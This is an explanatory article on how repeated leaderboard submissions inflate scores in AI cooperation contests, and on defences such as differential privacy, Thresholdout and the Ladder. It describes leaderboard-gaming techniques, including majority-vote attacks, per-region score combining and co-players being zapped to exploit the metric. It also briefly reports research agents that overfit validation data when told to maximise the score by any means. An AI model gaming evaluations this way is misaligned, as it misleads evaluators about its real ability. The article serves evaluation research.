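# How repeated leaderboard submissions distort multi-agent cooperation evaluations

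## How cooperation contests score agents, and how resubmission can mislead

A cooperation contest scores AI agents (programs that observe a situation and choose actions in it) on how well they cooperate with others. Research teams build the agents, and the organisers score them in simulated games alongside agents that the teams did not build. Examples include the 2023 Melting Pot contest, for agents that act in small video-game worlds, and the 2024 Concordia contest, for agents built on language models.

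Contest organisers hide some of the test games because they want to know how an agent will behave among strangers. But teams usually submit many times, and they use the leaderboard score from each attempt to decide what to change. A high final score may therefore partly reflect what the team learned about the test from its earlier scores, rather than skill at cooperation alone. The difference matters most when someone cites the score as evidence that an agent is safe to release among people and other agents.

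### A game with mixed motives

Most games in these contests are mixed-motive games, in which all players can gain from cooperation but each would rather leave the effort to the others. The standard example is Clean Up, which comes from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which seven players share a map with an orchard and a river. Players earn one point for each apple they collect. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate and slows the growth of the apples, which stops completely beyond a certain level. A player can clean only a little of the river at a time, and only at close range, so they have to leave the orchard and earn nothing while cleaning. Players can also zap one another with a beam that removes the target from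 the game for 50 steps.

In the short run, each player does best by staying among the apples while somebody else cleans, but if all seven do this, nobody scores. Hughes and colleagues give exact conditions for such a dilemma. Each player must score more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects (here, when nobody cleans), and more than when it cooperates while the others defect. Defection must also be tempting through fear (a defector does better than a cooperator when few others cooperate), greed (a defector does better when many others cooperate), or both. To check that the game meets these conditions, they removed some agents' ability to clean, trained the agents in the game, and compared the payoffs.

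### Substrates, co-players and scenarios

The 2023 contest used Melting Pot, a suite of test games. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes each test, or scenario, as a substrate plus a background population. The substrate is the simulated world without its players, which in Clean Up means the map, the river, the apples and the rules that govern them. The background population is the set of co-players that the organisers supply. The agents under test, called focal agents, are usually several copies of one team's submission. Each scenario has one substrate, one set of co-players and a fixed number of places for each side.

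Teams may train on the substrate as much as they like, but the rules keep the test's co-players out of training. What the test measures is therefore adjustment to unfamiliar company, on a map the agent already knows. Clean Up's published scenarios show how much the company matters:

- Three focal agents join four altruists, who clean most of the time and do not react to idle visitors. The best thing the visitors can do, for the group as well as for themselves, is eat.
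- Four focal agents share the map with three free riders who never clean. The four have to do all the cleaning.
- Three focal agents join four turn-takers, who clean for 200 steps, eat for 200 steps, and so on. The focal agents do well to clean while the turn-takers eat.
- Five focal agents meet two suspicious reciprocators, who start cleaning only when at least three others are already at it.

An agent with one fixed habit will fail somewhere on this list.

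Scenarios also differ in which group is the majority. In resident mode, the focal agents outnumber the co-players, and the scenario usually tests whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In visitor mode, the focal agents are the minority and have to adapt to the co-players' existing conventions. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a manufacturer of self-driving cars, which cannot know in advance whether its cars will be rare or make up most of the traffic.

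The organisers train the co-players by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. When one reward cannot produce the behaviour they want, they train several simple behaviours and combine them with a short script of if-then rules. This makes it easy to produce many kinds of co-player, but a co-player's behaviour can then depend on one or two numbers, such as a threshold of three cleaners or a period of 200 steps. A team that finds the number gains an advantage with that co-player that may not extend to any other.

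The main score is the focal per-capita return. If a scenario has m focal agents, and Rᵢ is the total reward that focal agent i can expect over an episode (one complete play of the game), then

focal per-capita return = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / m

If three focal agents collect 40, 10 and 10 apples, the score is their mean, 20, and the co-players' apples are not counted. According to AIcrowd (2023), the platform that hosted the Melting Pot contest, the organisers ranked entries by first rescaling the return in each scenario so that the worst of a set of published baseline agents would score 0 and the best would score 1, with values outside that range allowed. They then averaged the scores over the scenarios in each substrate, and then over the four substrates. Under such a rule, a single scenario can affect the overall score considerably. For example, if each of the four substrates had three scenarios,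 an agent that improved from 0.4 to 1.0 in only one scenario would gain 0.05 overall.

### The life of an entry

A team starts with the public scenarios, whose code and co-players it can inspect and run on its own machines. It trains an agent, submits it and receives a score. In the 2023 contest, each team could submit twice a day. For most of the contest, the score came from the public scenarios alone. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers added scores from a sample of hidden scenarios in the last stretch before the deadline. Teams could not see the code or co-players for these scenarios, but they could see their scores and adjust their agents. Each team then chose up to three of its submissions, the organisers ran them on the full set of hidden scenarios, and the best result counted.

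Other contests vary the arrangement. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a 2025 contest for language-model agents that had an open ladder for development, then a final round. For that round, the organisers froze the submissions and reset the ratings. The contest drew 944 agents from 76 teams, about twelve per team.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, describe the same loop for AI research agents, which now run it without a person at each step. In round t, the developer trains a model, requests its score on the held-out data, and uses the result to decide what to try in round t + 1. After T rounds, the developer reports the best model and its score. Because this model now depends on the data that produced its score, the score can be misleading. Suppose a team submits twenty versions of an agent that are equally good. Their scores will differ by luck, the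 team will keep the highest, and that score will probably overstate the agent's ability even though nobody has learned anything about the test. Deliberate tuning can increase the overstatement by an amount that depends on the number of submissions and the size of the test.

This is adaptive overfitting, which means fitting a test set by using its earlier scores to decide what to submit next. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, define it as "overfitting caused by test set reuse" and distinguish it from the many other reasons a model may do worse on new data. The contest literature often uses the term more loosely. Trivedi and colleagues, for instance, write that agents "overfit" both when they raised their own group's return without cooperating with the co-players and when they did well on only a few substrates. Both failings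 can occur without any reuse of test scores.

Repeated submission can lead to adaptive overfitting, but doesn't always. Bertran and colleagues note that benchmark-driven machine learning has shown surprisingly little of it, although their own research agents overfit reliably once given access to the validation data and told to maximise the score by any means.

### Three parts of a score difference

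The natural check is to run the finished agent on new scenarios and see whether its score falls, though a fall can have several causes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) faced this problem in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, when they built new test sets for two well-known collections of labelled images. They split the difference between old and new results into three parts. They used error rates and images, while the version below uses scores, where higher is better, and scenarios.

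Let S be the old set of scenarios, the one that gave feedback, and D the source it came from, meaning the organisers' whole procedure for choosing co-players and mixing them with focal agents. Let S′ and D′ be the new set and its source. Write Q(S) for an agent's average score on the scenarios in S, and Q(D) for the average it would get over everything the source could produce. Then

Q(S) − Q(S′) = [Q(S) − Q(D)] + [Q(D) − Q(D′)] + [Q(D′) − Q(S′)]

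The bracketed term Q(S) − Q(D) is the adaptivity gap. It is the agent's score on S, the scenarios that guided its development, minus its score on D, the kind of scenario S represents. If the agent were fixed before anyone saw a score from S, the gap would come only from chance in which scenarios were drawn, and it would average zero. Repeated submission tends to make the gap positive, and adaptive overfitting causes this systematic excess.

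The distribution gap is Q(D) − Q(D′). If the new co-players are harder to work with than the old ones, scores may fall for every agent, including those whose developers never looked at a leaderboard.

The remaining term, Q(D′) − Q(S′), is sampling error, because the new set is a finite draw and may happen to be easy or hard. Recht and colleagues could nearly ignore it, since with 10,000 images the 95% confidence interval for an accuracy is at most about ±1 percentage point. Cooperation contests have far fewer scenarios than that. If an agent's scores vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.3, its average over twelve of them has a standard error of about 0.09. Running more episodes of the same twelve helps little, because it gives a more precise measure of how the agent behaves with those co-players but no information about co-players the organisers did not draw. The effective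 sample size, meaning the number of independent test units, is therefore closer to the number of distinct scenarios or co-player types than to the number of episodes.

In a hypothetical case, an agent scores 0.80 on the old scenarios and 0.60 on new ones. Its average is 0.72 over the old source and 0.62 over the new source. Of the 0.20 drop, 0.08 comes from adaptivity (0.80 − 0.72), 0.10 from harder co-players (0.72 − 0.62) and 0.02 from chance (0.62 − 0.60). In practice, evaluators observe only the 0.80 and the 0.60, so they cannot separate these parts using a single agent's results.

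The cleanest way to remove the distribution gap is for organisers to divide one large pool of scenarios at random, give feedback on one part and seal the other until the contest is over. D and D′ are then the same, so any remaining gap between the scores comes from adaptivity and chance. Recht and colleagues knew of no such sealed part for their image collections. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, routinely does something similar. It splits each test set at random into a public part, which supplies the scores shown during the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. Roelofs and colleagues use the difference between the two scores to estimate the adaptivity gap.

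Scenarios need to be divided more carefully than images. If the same suspicious reciprocator appears in both halves, an agent tuned to it will do well in both, and the comparison will show no gap. Putting all scenarios with a given type of co-player in the same half is probably safer, provided there are enough types to keep the halves comparable.

### Three faults that look alike on a leaderboard

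A high score can mislead in three ways: adaptive overfitting to the hidden scenarios, fitting the public scenarios, and exploiting the scoring rule. Each needs a different remedy. The examples of each use Clean Up, with invented agents and figures.

A team can fit its agent to hidden scenarios through leaderboard feedback. Suppose its agent alternates between eating and cleaning, and the team can adjust the number of steps between switches. Twelve hidden scenarios give feedback, and in one of them, unknown to the team, the co-players take turns with a period of 170 steps. Over ten days the team submits twenty versions, each with a different setting. The overall score rises from 0.70 to 0.75 when the setting is 170, so the team keeps that version. In the sealed scenarios, the turn-takers have other periods between 100 and 300 steps, and the tuned agent scores 0.70, the same as the version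 the team started with.

A team can fit its agent to the public scenarios without using a leaderboard. Suppose another team reads the public code, sees that the turn-taking agents switch every 200 steps and begin by cleaning, and writes an agent that eats for 200 steps and then cleans for 200. This agent scores much higher on the public scenarios but no higher on the hidden ones, whether or not teams receive feedback on those. Limiting submissions would not prevent this, because the team can run the public scenarios on its own computers as often as it likes.

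Metric exploitation means raising the score in a way that the scoring rule permits but its designers did not want. Suppose a resident scenario has six focal agents and one co-player, and each collects 20 apples. A team then trains its agents to zap the co-player whenever it enters the orchard, so the co-player collects 2 apples and each focal agent collects 22. The score rises by a tenth, but the group's total falls from 140 to 134. Trivedi and colleagues describe a similar case in the Melting Pot contest, where two focal agents eliminated the only co-player and then shared the territory. A scoring rule can also fail to measure what it was meant to even when entrants aren't trying to exploit it. According to *MINDGAMES*, rankings in one game of the 2025 contest could reflect an agent's survival of its opponents' errors as much as its skill.

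| | Public scenarios | Hidden scenarios with feedback | Sealed scenarios, same source | Co-players' return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting hidden scenarios through feedback | little change | rises | little or no gain | no fixed pattern |
| Fitting public scenarios | rises | little or no gain | little or no gain | no fixed pattern |
| Metric exploitation | rises | rises | rises | often falls |
| Real improvement in cooperation | rises | rises | rises | usually holds or rises |

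The comparison in the middle of the table, between hidden scenarios that gave feedback and sealed ones from the same source, identifies adaptive overfitting. It works best on changes in score, because if the organisers run an early and a late version of an agent on both sets, chance differences between the sets affect both versions in much the same way and largely cancel out. The organisers can then measure how much of the gain on the feedback scenarios also appears on the sealed ones. In the turn-taking example, none of it does. A gap of 0.05 in one team's score would still be well within the noise of a dozen scenarios, so a firm conclusion needs many teams or many more scenarios.

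The other rows are less clear-cut in practice. A fall from public to hidden scenarios suggests fitting to the public ones, but the hidden ones may simply be harder. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that several participants' agents scored markedly higher during development than in the final evaluation, and suggests overfitting as a possible cause. The evaluation also included some uncooperative co-players of a kind absent from the development phase, which may explain part of the fall. Overfitting can also occur without a fall in scores. If hidden scenarios closely resemble the public ones, an agent fitted to the public set will do well on both, and hiding more scenarios from the same source will not reveal the problem. Trivedi and colleagues suspected afterwards that their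 final scenarios had been more similar to the public ones than they had expected.

Sealed scenarios do not protect against metric exploitation, because zapping the co-player raises an agent's score just as much there. Detecting it requires a second measurement, and Agapiou and colleagues propose the co-players' per-capita return as an indication of the side effects that an agent's success has on everyone else. How to interpret this return depends on the scenario. In the Clean Up scenario with four altruists, who clean and seldom eat, the co-players' return will be low whatever the visitors do, and visitors who eat all the apples are doing what the designers intended.

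## How much feedback can inflate a score

When a team submits several equally good versions of an agent and keeps the highest score, that score overstates the agent's ability. The size of the overstatement, which is part of the adaptivity gap, depends on how many versions the team tried and how much luck affects each score.

### The best of twenty equal agents

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper on language-model rankings, proves that the best of several noisy scores is too high on average. Let F(x) be the probability that one version scores x or less. The best of k versions scores x or less only if all k do, which has probability F(x)ᵏ if their scores are independent. This is smaller than F(x) unless F(x) is 0 or 1, so the best score is more likely than a single score to exceed x, and its average is higher.

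The proof works for any kind of luck, but finding the size of the effect takes a more specific model. Write the score of version j in scenario i as

score = a + dᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here a is the ability that all the versions share, dᵢ is how easy scenario i is for all of them, and eᵢⱼ is how much better or worse version j happens to suit that scenario. When the organisers average over n scenarios, a and the average of the dᵢ are the same for every version. Only the average of the eᵢⱼ differs, so the team ends up with the version whose quirks happened to suit these particular scenarios. If the eᵢⱼ are independent with standard deviation σ, their average has a standard error of σ/√n. For normally distributed scores (scores that follow the bell curve), the result in de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, then gives

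inflation = (σ/√n) × c(k)

where c(k) is the average value of the largest of k independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

*Beyond the high score* (2025), which analyses the Melting Pot contest's results, uses a scale on which 0 is the worst baseline agent and 1 is the best. If σ is 0.3 on that scale, the standard error over 12 scenarios is 0.3/√12, or 0.087. For 20 submissions, c(k) is 1.87, so the inflation is 1.87 × 0.087, or about 0.16, which is roughly a sixth of the gap between the worst and best baselines. On a test with 10,000 independent yes-or-no items, the standard deviation of one item is at most 0.5, so the standard error is at most 0.005 and the same 20 submissions inflate the score by less than 0.01.

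| Versions submitted | Multiplier c(k) | Inflation with 12 scenarios | Inflation with 100 scenarios | Most inflation with 10,000 yes-or-no items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.013 |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few submissions. Cutting a team's allowance from 100 submissions to 20 lowers the inflation only from 0.22 to 0.16, while increasing the number of scenarios from 12 to 100 reduces it by almost two thirds.

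The 0.3 figure is an assumption, and it may be too high for a team that makes small adjustments to one agent. Such versions behave alike in most scenarios, so their scores differ less. If σ were 0.1, twenty submissions would add about 0.05. De la Pena and colleagues prove that real differences in quality between versions can only reduce the inflation, because a clearly better version will usually win whether or not it is lucky.

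*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect on a real leaderboard, SWE-bench Verified, which had scored 173 language-model entries on 500 programming tasks. The leader there is chosen from many developers' entries rather than from one team's versions. The researchers repeatedly drew 268 of the tasks at random, found the leader on each draw, and measured how far its score there exceeded its score on all 500. After scaling this excess to the full number of tasks, they estimated that the two joint leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 percentage points too high. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across the 14 benchmarks they examined, the estimated excess for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

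The top 13 entries on SWE-bench Verified were statistically indistinguishable. For 13 equally good entries with independent luck, the formula above gives an inflation of about 3 points. The estimate of 0.9 is probably lower because strong models tend to solve and fail the same tasks, so luck separates their scores less.

### More episodes or more scenarios

Organisers can run each agent for more episodes, but this removes only some of the luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger set that nobody sees. The variance of an average score then has one part that comes from which questions were in the draw and another that comes from randomness in the answers. For a contest with n scenarios, the equivalent is

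variance = (between-scenario variance / n) + (within-scenario variance / total episodes)

The between-scenario variance is σ² in the best-of-k calculation. The within-scenario variance measures how much an agent's score varies across repeated runs of the same scenario.

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 between scenarios and 0.4 within them. With 12 scenarios and 20 episodes of each, the variance is 0.09/12 + 0.16/240, which gives a standard error of 0.090. With 80 episodes of each, the variance is 0.09/12 + 0.16/960, and the standard error is 0.088. Four times as much computing therefore barely reduces the standard error, and no number of episodes of these 12 scenarios could bring it below 0.087. If the organisers spread the original 240 episodes over 48 scenarios, with five episodes of each, it would fall to 0.050.

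For the same reason, rerunning the winning agent is a weak check. With 20 episodes per scenario, the best of twenty equally good versions would score about 0.17 too high. A rerun on the same scenarios with fresh random events would lower its score by only about 0.01 on average, because the agent still suits those 12 scenarios unusually well. An organiser who saw such a small drop might wrongly conclude that the original score was accurate.

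Xu and colleagues turn the calculation round to ask how many test items a benchmark needs. To keep the inflation below a chosen level ε, the number of scenarios should be at least about

n = (σ × c(k) / ε)²

With σ at 0.3 and 20 submissions, keeping the inflation below 0.05 requires about 126 scenarios, and below 0.02 about 785. The whole Melting Pot suite had about 85 scenarios when Leibo and colleagues first described it.

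Even these numbers are too low if the scenarios are not independent of one another. Suppose the same suspicious reciprocator appears in three scenarios with different numbers of focal agents. A version that happens to suit its threshold will gain in all three, so the three scenarios provide less information than three unrelated ones would. If n scenarios fall into groups of g, and results within a group have correlation ρ, then

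effective sample size = n / (1 + (g − 1)ρ)

If twelve scenarios use four co-player types, three scenarios per type, and results within a type have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is only six. The inflation from 20 submissions is then 0.23, up from 0.16 with twelve independent scenarios. If each type produced identical results in all its scenarios, the effective sample size would be four and the inflation 0.28.

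Language-model tests have the same problem, and Miller measured it using Anthropic's models. The MGSM test has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 mathematics problems in several languages each. Grouping the versions of each problem when calculating the standard error made it 1.88 times as large. On DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage, grouping them by passage made it 3.05 times as large.

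All these figures are rough when there are only a dozen scenarios. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that tests with fewer than a few hundred items should not use error bars based on the central limit theorem (the result that averages of many independent values are close to normally distributed). Contest organisers also have to estimate σ from the same few scenarios, so they cannot know it accurately.

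### Fixed and adaptive submissions

So far the team has only chosen among versions it could have written before the contest began. Real teams use their scores to decide what to build next, and in the worst case this inflates scores much faster.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, begin with the simpler case, in which k submissions are fixed in advance. If a score is an average over n independent test items and each item counts between 0 and 1, the probability that it misses its true value by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n). The probability that at least one of k scores misses by that much is at most k times as large, or 2k·exp(−2ε²n). If the organisers will accept a probability δ of such a miss, solving for ε gives

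ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n)

The error therefore grows as √(log k / n). The best-of-k inflation follows the same pattern, since c(k) is at most √(2 ln k).

This argument fails once a submission depends on earlier scores, because the agent is no longer independent of the items that test it. Counting the possible submissions shows roughly how much larger the error can get. On a test of n yes-or-no items, a score can take n + 1 values. If an entrant follows a definite plan for responding to scores, then after k − 1 scores the plan could have led to any of (n + 1)ᵏ⁻¹ different submissions. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) uses this count in its analysis. All of these submissions could be listed before the contest, so the bound for fixed submissions applies to the list. The logarithm of its length is (k − 1)·log(n + 1), so the possible error is about √(k·log n / n).

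Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, give the worst-case error for yes-or-no tests as √(k/n), up to a constant factor, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. This applies to adaptive submissions, which can depend on earlier scores. For submissions fixed in advance, the error grows only as √(log k / n). Ignoring constants, 1,000 submissions on 10,000 items give an error of about 0.32 if they are adaptive and 0.03 if they are fixed. The error at 20 submissions doubles by 80 if they are adaptive, but only by 160,000 if they are fixed. With 12 scenarios and 20 submissions, √(k/n) is already more than 1, so the theory sets no useful limit on how misleading the final score could be.

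### A high score from random guesses

Blum and Hardt show that an entrant can reach the worst case with a simple procedure. Their test has n hidden answers, each 0 or 1, and the entrant knows nothing about them.

1. The entrant submits k lists of random answers and receives a score for each.
2. The entrant keeps the lists that got at least half the answers right and throws away the others.
3. For each test item, the entrant takes a majority vote among the kept lists, and submits the result as a final list.

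Suppose there are 4,000 hidden answers and 400 random lists. A typical list gets 2,000 right, give or take about 32. The better half of the lists average about 25 more than 2,000, so each kept list is right about 50.6% of the time. Each is a very weak clue about any one answer, but the errors of about 200 kept lists mostly cancel in a vote. By a rough calculation, a list made by majority vote scores about 57%, and starting with 1,000 random lists would raise that to about 61%. If the entrant had instead picked the best of the 400 lists, it would have scored about 52%.

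Blum and Hardt's simulation used 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard scores. The final list's leaderboard score rose with the number of submissions, but its accuracy on the other 8,000 answers stayed near 50% because those answers did not affect the scores. The entrant did not need to know which answers counted towards the leaderboard. Rounding scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle does, made little difference, since the procedure works as long as scores are accurate to about 1/√n, where n is the number of answers used for scoring (0.016 here).

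Only the final submission depends on earlier scores, so a single round of adaptation is enough to inflate the score. An honest team can unintentionally combine weak clues about the test in much the same way if it tries many small changes to an agent and merges every change that raised the score. In a cooperation contest, the merged agent will gain only if the changes still work together, which is less certain than with a list of separate answers.

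Tests are harder to overfit when each item has more possible answers. Feldman and colleagues show that with m possible answers per item, the worst-case inflation falls to about √(k/(mn)), or k/n where that is larger, ignoring logarithmic factors. In *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, Acharya (2019) found computationally efficient procedures that reach this limit. The limit applies to an entrant who starts with no information about the answers, so Feldman and colleagues also tried a more realistic attack on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 categories and 50,000 test images. Their attacker started with a model that was right about 75% of the time and focused on the images where it was unsure, considering only the two likeliest labels for each. This raised the score by about 3 percentage points after 5,000 submissions. Feldman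 and colleagues doubt that a well-meaning researcher would do anything so elaborate by accident.

### Scores broken down by part

A single total does not show where an agent did well. If organisers publish a separate score for each part of the test, a team can combine the versions that did best on each part.

The best-of-k formula shows how much more a score can be inflated when feedback is more detailed. Suppose 12 scenarios divide evenly among four substrates, and a team has submitted 20 equally good versions. If the team sees only a total, the winner's inflation is 0.16. If it sees a score for each substrate, it can pick the best version separately for each group of three scenarios, where the standard error is 0.3/√3, or 0.17, so the inflation is 0.17 × 1.87, or about 0.32. An agent can easily tell an orchard from another map, so a combined agent could switch to the chosen version at the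 start of each game. If the team sees a score for each scenario, and the agent can recognise its co-players quickly, the inflation could reach 0.3 × 1.87, or 0.56. In general, splitting a total into p equal parts multiplies the possible inflation by √p.

*The Algonauts Project 2023 Challenge* (2023) describes a 2023 contest to predict how people's brains respond to pictures of natural scenes. The official result was a single average over all the measured points on the brain's surface. But entrants could also download 495 separate scores for regions of the brain. In *Issue*, a thread on the contest's forum, an entrant posting as huze (2023) warned the organisers that a team could overfit by choosing the best submission for each region.

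The organisers replied that the detailed scores were useful to participants, and that the entrant's own simulation showed a possible gain of 1% or less. huze then tried the method on the real leaderboard. Four submissions had scored between 54.74 and 56.12, and a script that chose among them region by region produced a new entry that scored 57.21. Combining all eight submissions made by then, including the earlier combination, raised the score to 58.27. The script had predicted about 60, so the gain was smaller than predicted even on the test that had supplied the feedback.

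Some of the improvement may have been real, because different models may be better at predicting different regions. Only new data could settle this, and huze had suggested a second test set that would be scored just once. The organisers kept the existing arrangement, relying on submission limits, a ban on multiple accounts, and a rule that winners had to share their code.

The kind of score matters as well as the number of scores. A count of correct answers doesn't show which answers were correct. Log-loss, which many Kaggle contests use, also depends on how confident each answer was, so an entrant can choose a different confidence for each item so that each possible set of correct answers produces a different total. The entrant can then work out several answers from one score. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) describes an attack on log-loss that achieved a perfect score in the first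 stage of a contest on cervical cancer screening and ranked fourth of 848. Cooperation scores are also finely graded because they are averages of rewards, but a team can control an agent's reward in each scenario much less precisely than the confidence of an answer.

### Where cooperation contests differ from the theory

The formulas assume that organisers draw test items independently from a fixed source, but Melting Pot's designers built each scenario to test a behaviour they had chosen. The 12 scenarios might represent the range of behaviours better than 12 random draws if the designers covered that range carefully, or might be worth only four or five draws if they reused a few favourite designs. Neither σ/√n nor the bounds for adaptive entrants can distinguish these cases. The calculations also leave out the distribution gap.

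Feldman and colleagues derive their worst case for an entrant who knows nothing about the answers. A cooperation team starts with much more knowledge, because it can train in the substrate and inspect the public co-players, which probably resemble the hidden ones. This could make a hidden scenario much easier to fit than a set of unknown labels. In Clean Up, for example, a suspicious reciprocator waits for a certain number of cleaners, and that number has only a handful of possible values. If a team guessed that such a co-player was present and received a separate score for the scenario, it might find the right value in a few submissions.

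Assuming a worst-case entrant, by contrast, tends to overstate the risk. Teams usually want a good agent rather than the most misleading score they can get, and they rarely submit anything like a random guess. Their submissions also tend to resemble one another. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* shows that this similarity can greatly reduce the risk even when entrants adapt. In one case, the error grows roughly as √(√k / n) rather than √(k/n), so 400 similar submissions carry about the same risk as 20 in the general bound. Theory alone cannot predict where a real contest will fall between the fixed and adaptive cases, but the many past Kaggle contests give some indication.

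## Differential privacy, the reusable holdout and the Ladder

Organisers can keep giving feedback while limiting overfitting by adding random noise to each score, or by releasing a new score only when it shows a clear improvement. Both methods are proven to limit overfitting however cleverly entrants use the feedback, but the proofs require far more test items than most cooperation contests have.

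### Why privacy limits overfitting

Differential privacy began as a way to publish statistics about a group of people while revealing very little about any one of them. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed that it also limits overfitting. If replacing one test item, such as a particular co-player, would hardly change the released scores, an entrant can't learn much about that item from the scores.

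The definition compares two test sets, S and S′, that differ in a single item. A procedure M takes a test set and releases something partly random, such as a noisy score. It is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible releases,

P[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × P[M(S′) ∈ O]

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Replacing one item can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 1.11 when ε = 0.1, and by at most about 2.7 when ε = 1. A looser version of the definition adds a small number, δ, to the right-hand side.

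The usual way to make an average score private is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. If each of n items scores between 0 and 1, replacing one item changes the average by at most 1/n, so noise with scale 1/(nε) is enough for ε-differential privacy. The scale is also the noise's average absolute value.

Two properties make differential privacy useful in a contest. Nothing an entrant does with a private score, including designing the next agent, can make that score less private. If organisers release k scores that are each ε-private, the whole set is kε-private, even when each submission depends on the scores before it.

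Differential privacy limits overfitting to the test items. Suppose a team uses differentially private scores to choose an agent. If the organisers had replaced one test item, x, with another, the team would have chosen each possible agent with nearly the same probability, even though x would have played no part in the choice. The chosen agent's expected score on x therefore can't be much higher than its expected score on a fresh item. For scores between 0 and 1, the difference is at most e^ε − 1, or 0.105 at ε = 0.1.

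This argument limits only the average inflation, and researchers already knew it informally. Dwork and colleagues proved a stronger result, their transfer theorem: if a private procedure chooses the agent, the agent's test score will, with high probability, be close to its true average. In one version, the two differ by more than τ with probability at most β, provided that

ε ≤ τ/2 and n ≥ 12 ln(4/β) / τ²

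For a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, ε can be at most 0.05 and the test needs about 5,260 items. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) explains that a private method only has to report scores accurately on the test set, because accuracy on the wider population then follows.

Plain averages can become badly wrong after roughly n adaptive submissions, but adding independent noise to each score raises that number to roughly n².

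### Thresholdout

Adding noise to every score uses up the privacy budget quickly. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed Thresholdout, an algorithm that draws on the hidden data only when it has to. It uses a training set that the analyst can see and a holdout set that the analyst can't. In a cooperation contest, these could be the public and the hidden scenarios.

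1. The organiser chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B, and adds Laplace noise of scale 2σ to the threshold.
2. For each submission, the algorithm calculates the average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. It compares the gap between the two averages with the noisy threshold, after adding fresh noise of scale 4σ.
4. If the gap is below the threshold, the algorithm returns the training score.
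5. If the gap is above the threshold, it returns the holdout score plus noise of scale σ, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.
6. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose T is 0.04 and the noise is small. If an agent scores 0.70 in training and 0.69 on the holdout, its developer gets back 0.70 and learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If an agent scores 0.80 in training and 0.69 on the holdout, its developer gets back about 0.69, which uses one unit of the budget. The holdout size needed for a given accuracy therefore depends mainly on how many submissions overfit the training set. It grows only with the logarithm of the total number of submissions.

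Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial data. The training and holdout sets had 10,000 examples each. Every example had 10,000 random attributes and an independent random label of 1 or −1, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets. It then picked the 500 of these with the strongest correlations in the training set and combined them in a vote.

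With an ordinary holdout, this classifier scored over 63% on both sets, averaged over 100 runs. The analyst had combined hundreds of weak clues about the holdout, much as Blum and Hardt's attacker does with random lists. With Thresholdout and T at 0.04, the classifier essentially did not overfit to the holdout. The accuracy Thresholdout reported could still be wrong by up to 0.04, because it returns the training score whenever the gap is within the threshold. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

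These experiments used less noise than the proof requires, and the proof's constants are very large. Under its formula, keeping 20 answers within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence and a budget of one requires about 1.1 million holdout items. The experiments suggest that far fewer can be enough, but they included only one kind of analyst.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder specifically for leaderboards. It reduces the number of different feedback histories a team could receive, and so the number of submissions the team's plan could lead to, without adding noise. As in the earlier counting argument for adaptive submissions, fewer possible submissions mean a smaller possible error.

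The organisers choose a step size, η. When a team's new score beats its best released score by more than η, the organisers release the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise they repeat the old one. With a step of 0.05, a team whose four submissions score 0.62, 0.64, 0.57 and 0.71 sees 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.70, so it can't tell that its second agent scored higher than its third.

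Because scores lie between 0 and 1, a team can see at most about 1/η improvements, however often it submits. Everything the team has learned comes down to which submissions produced those improvements and what scores they received, so relatively few histories are possible. From this, Blum and Hardt prove that after k submissions the released score is within ε + η of the true average of the best submission so far, except with probability at most

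exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4k/η) + 1)

Here ε is a margin of error, not a privacy parameter. With the best step size, the error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt also show that no method can guarantee an error smaller than about √(log k / n), even if entrants fix every submission in advance.

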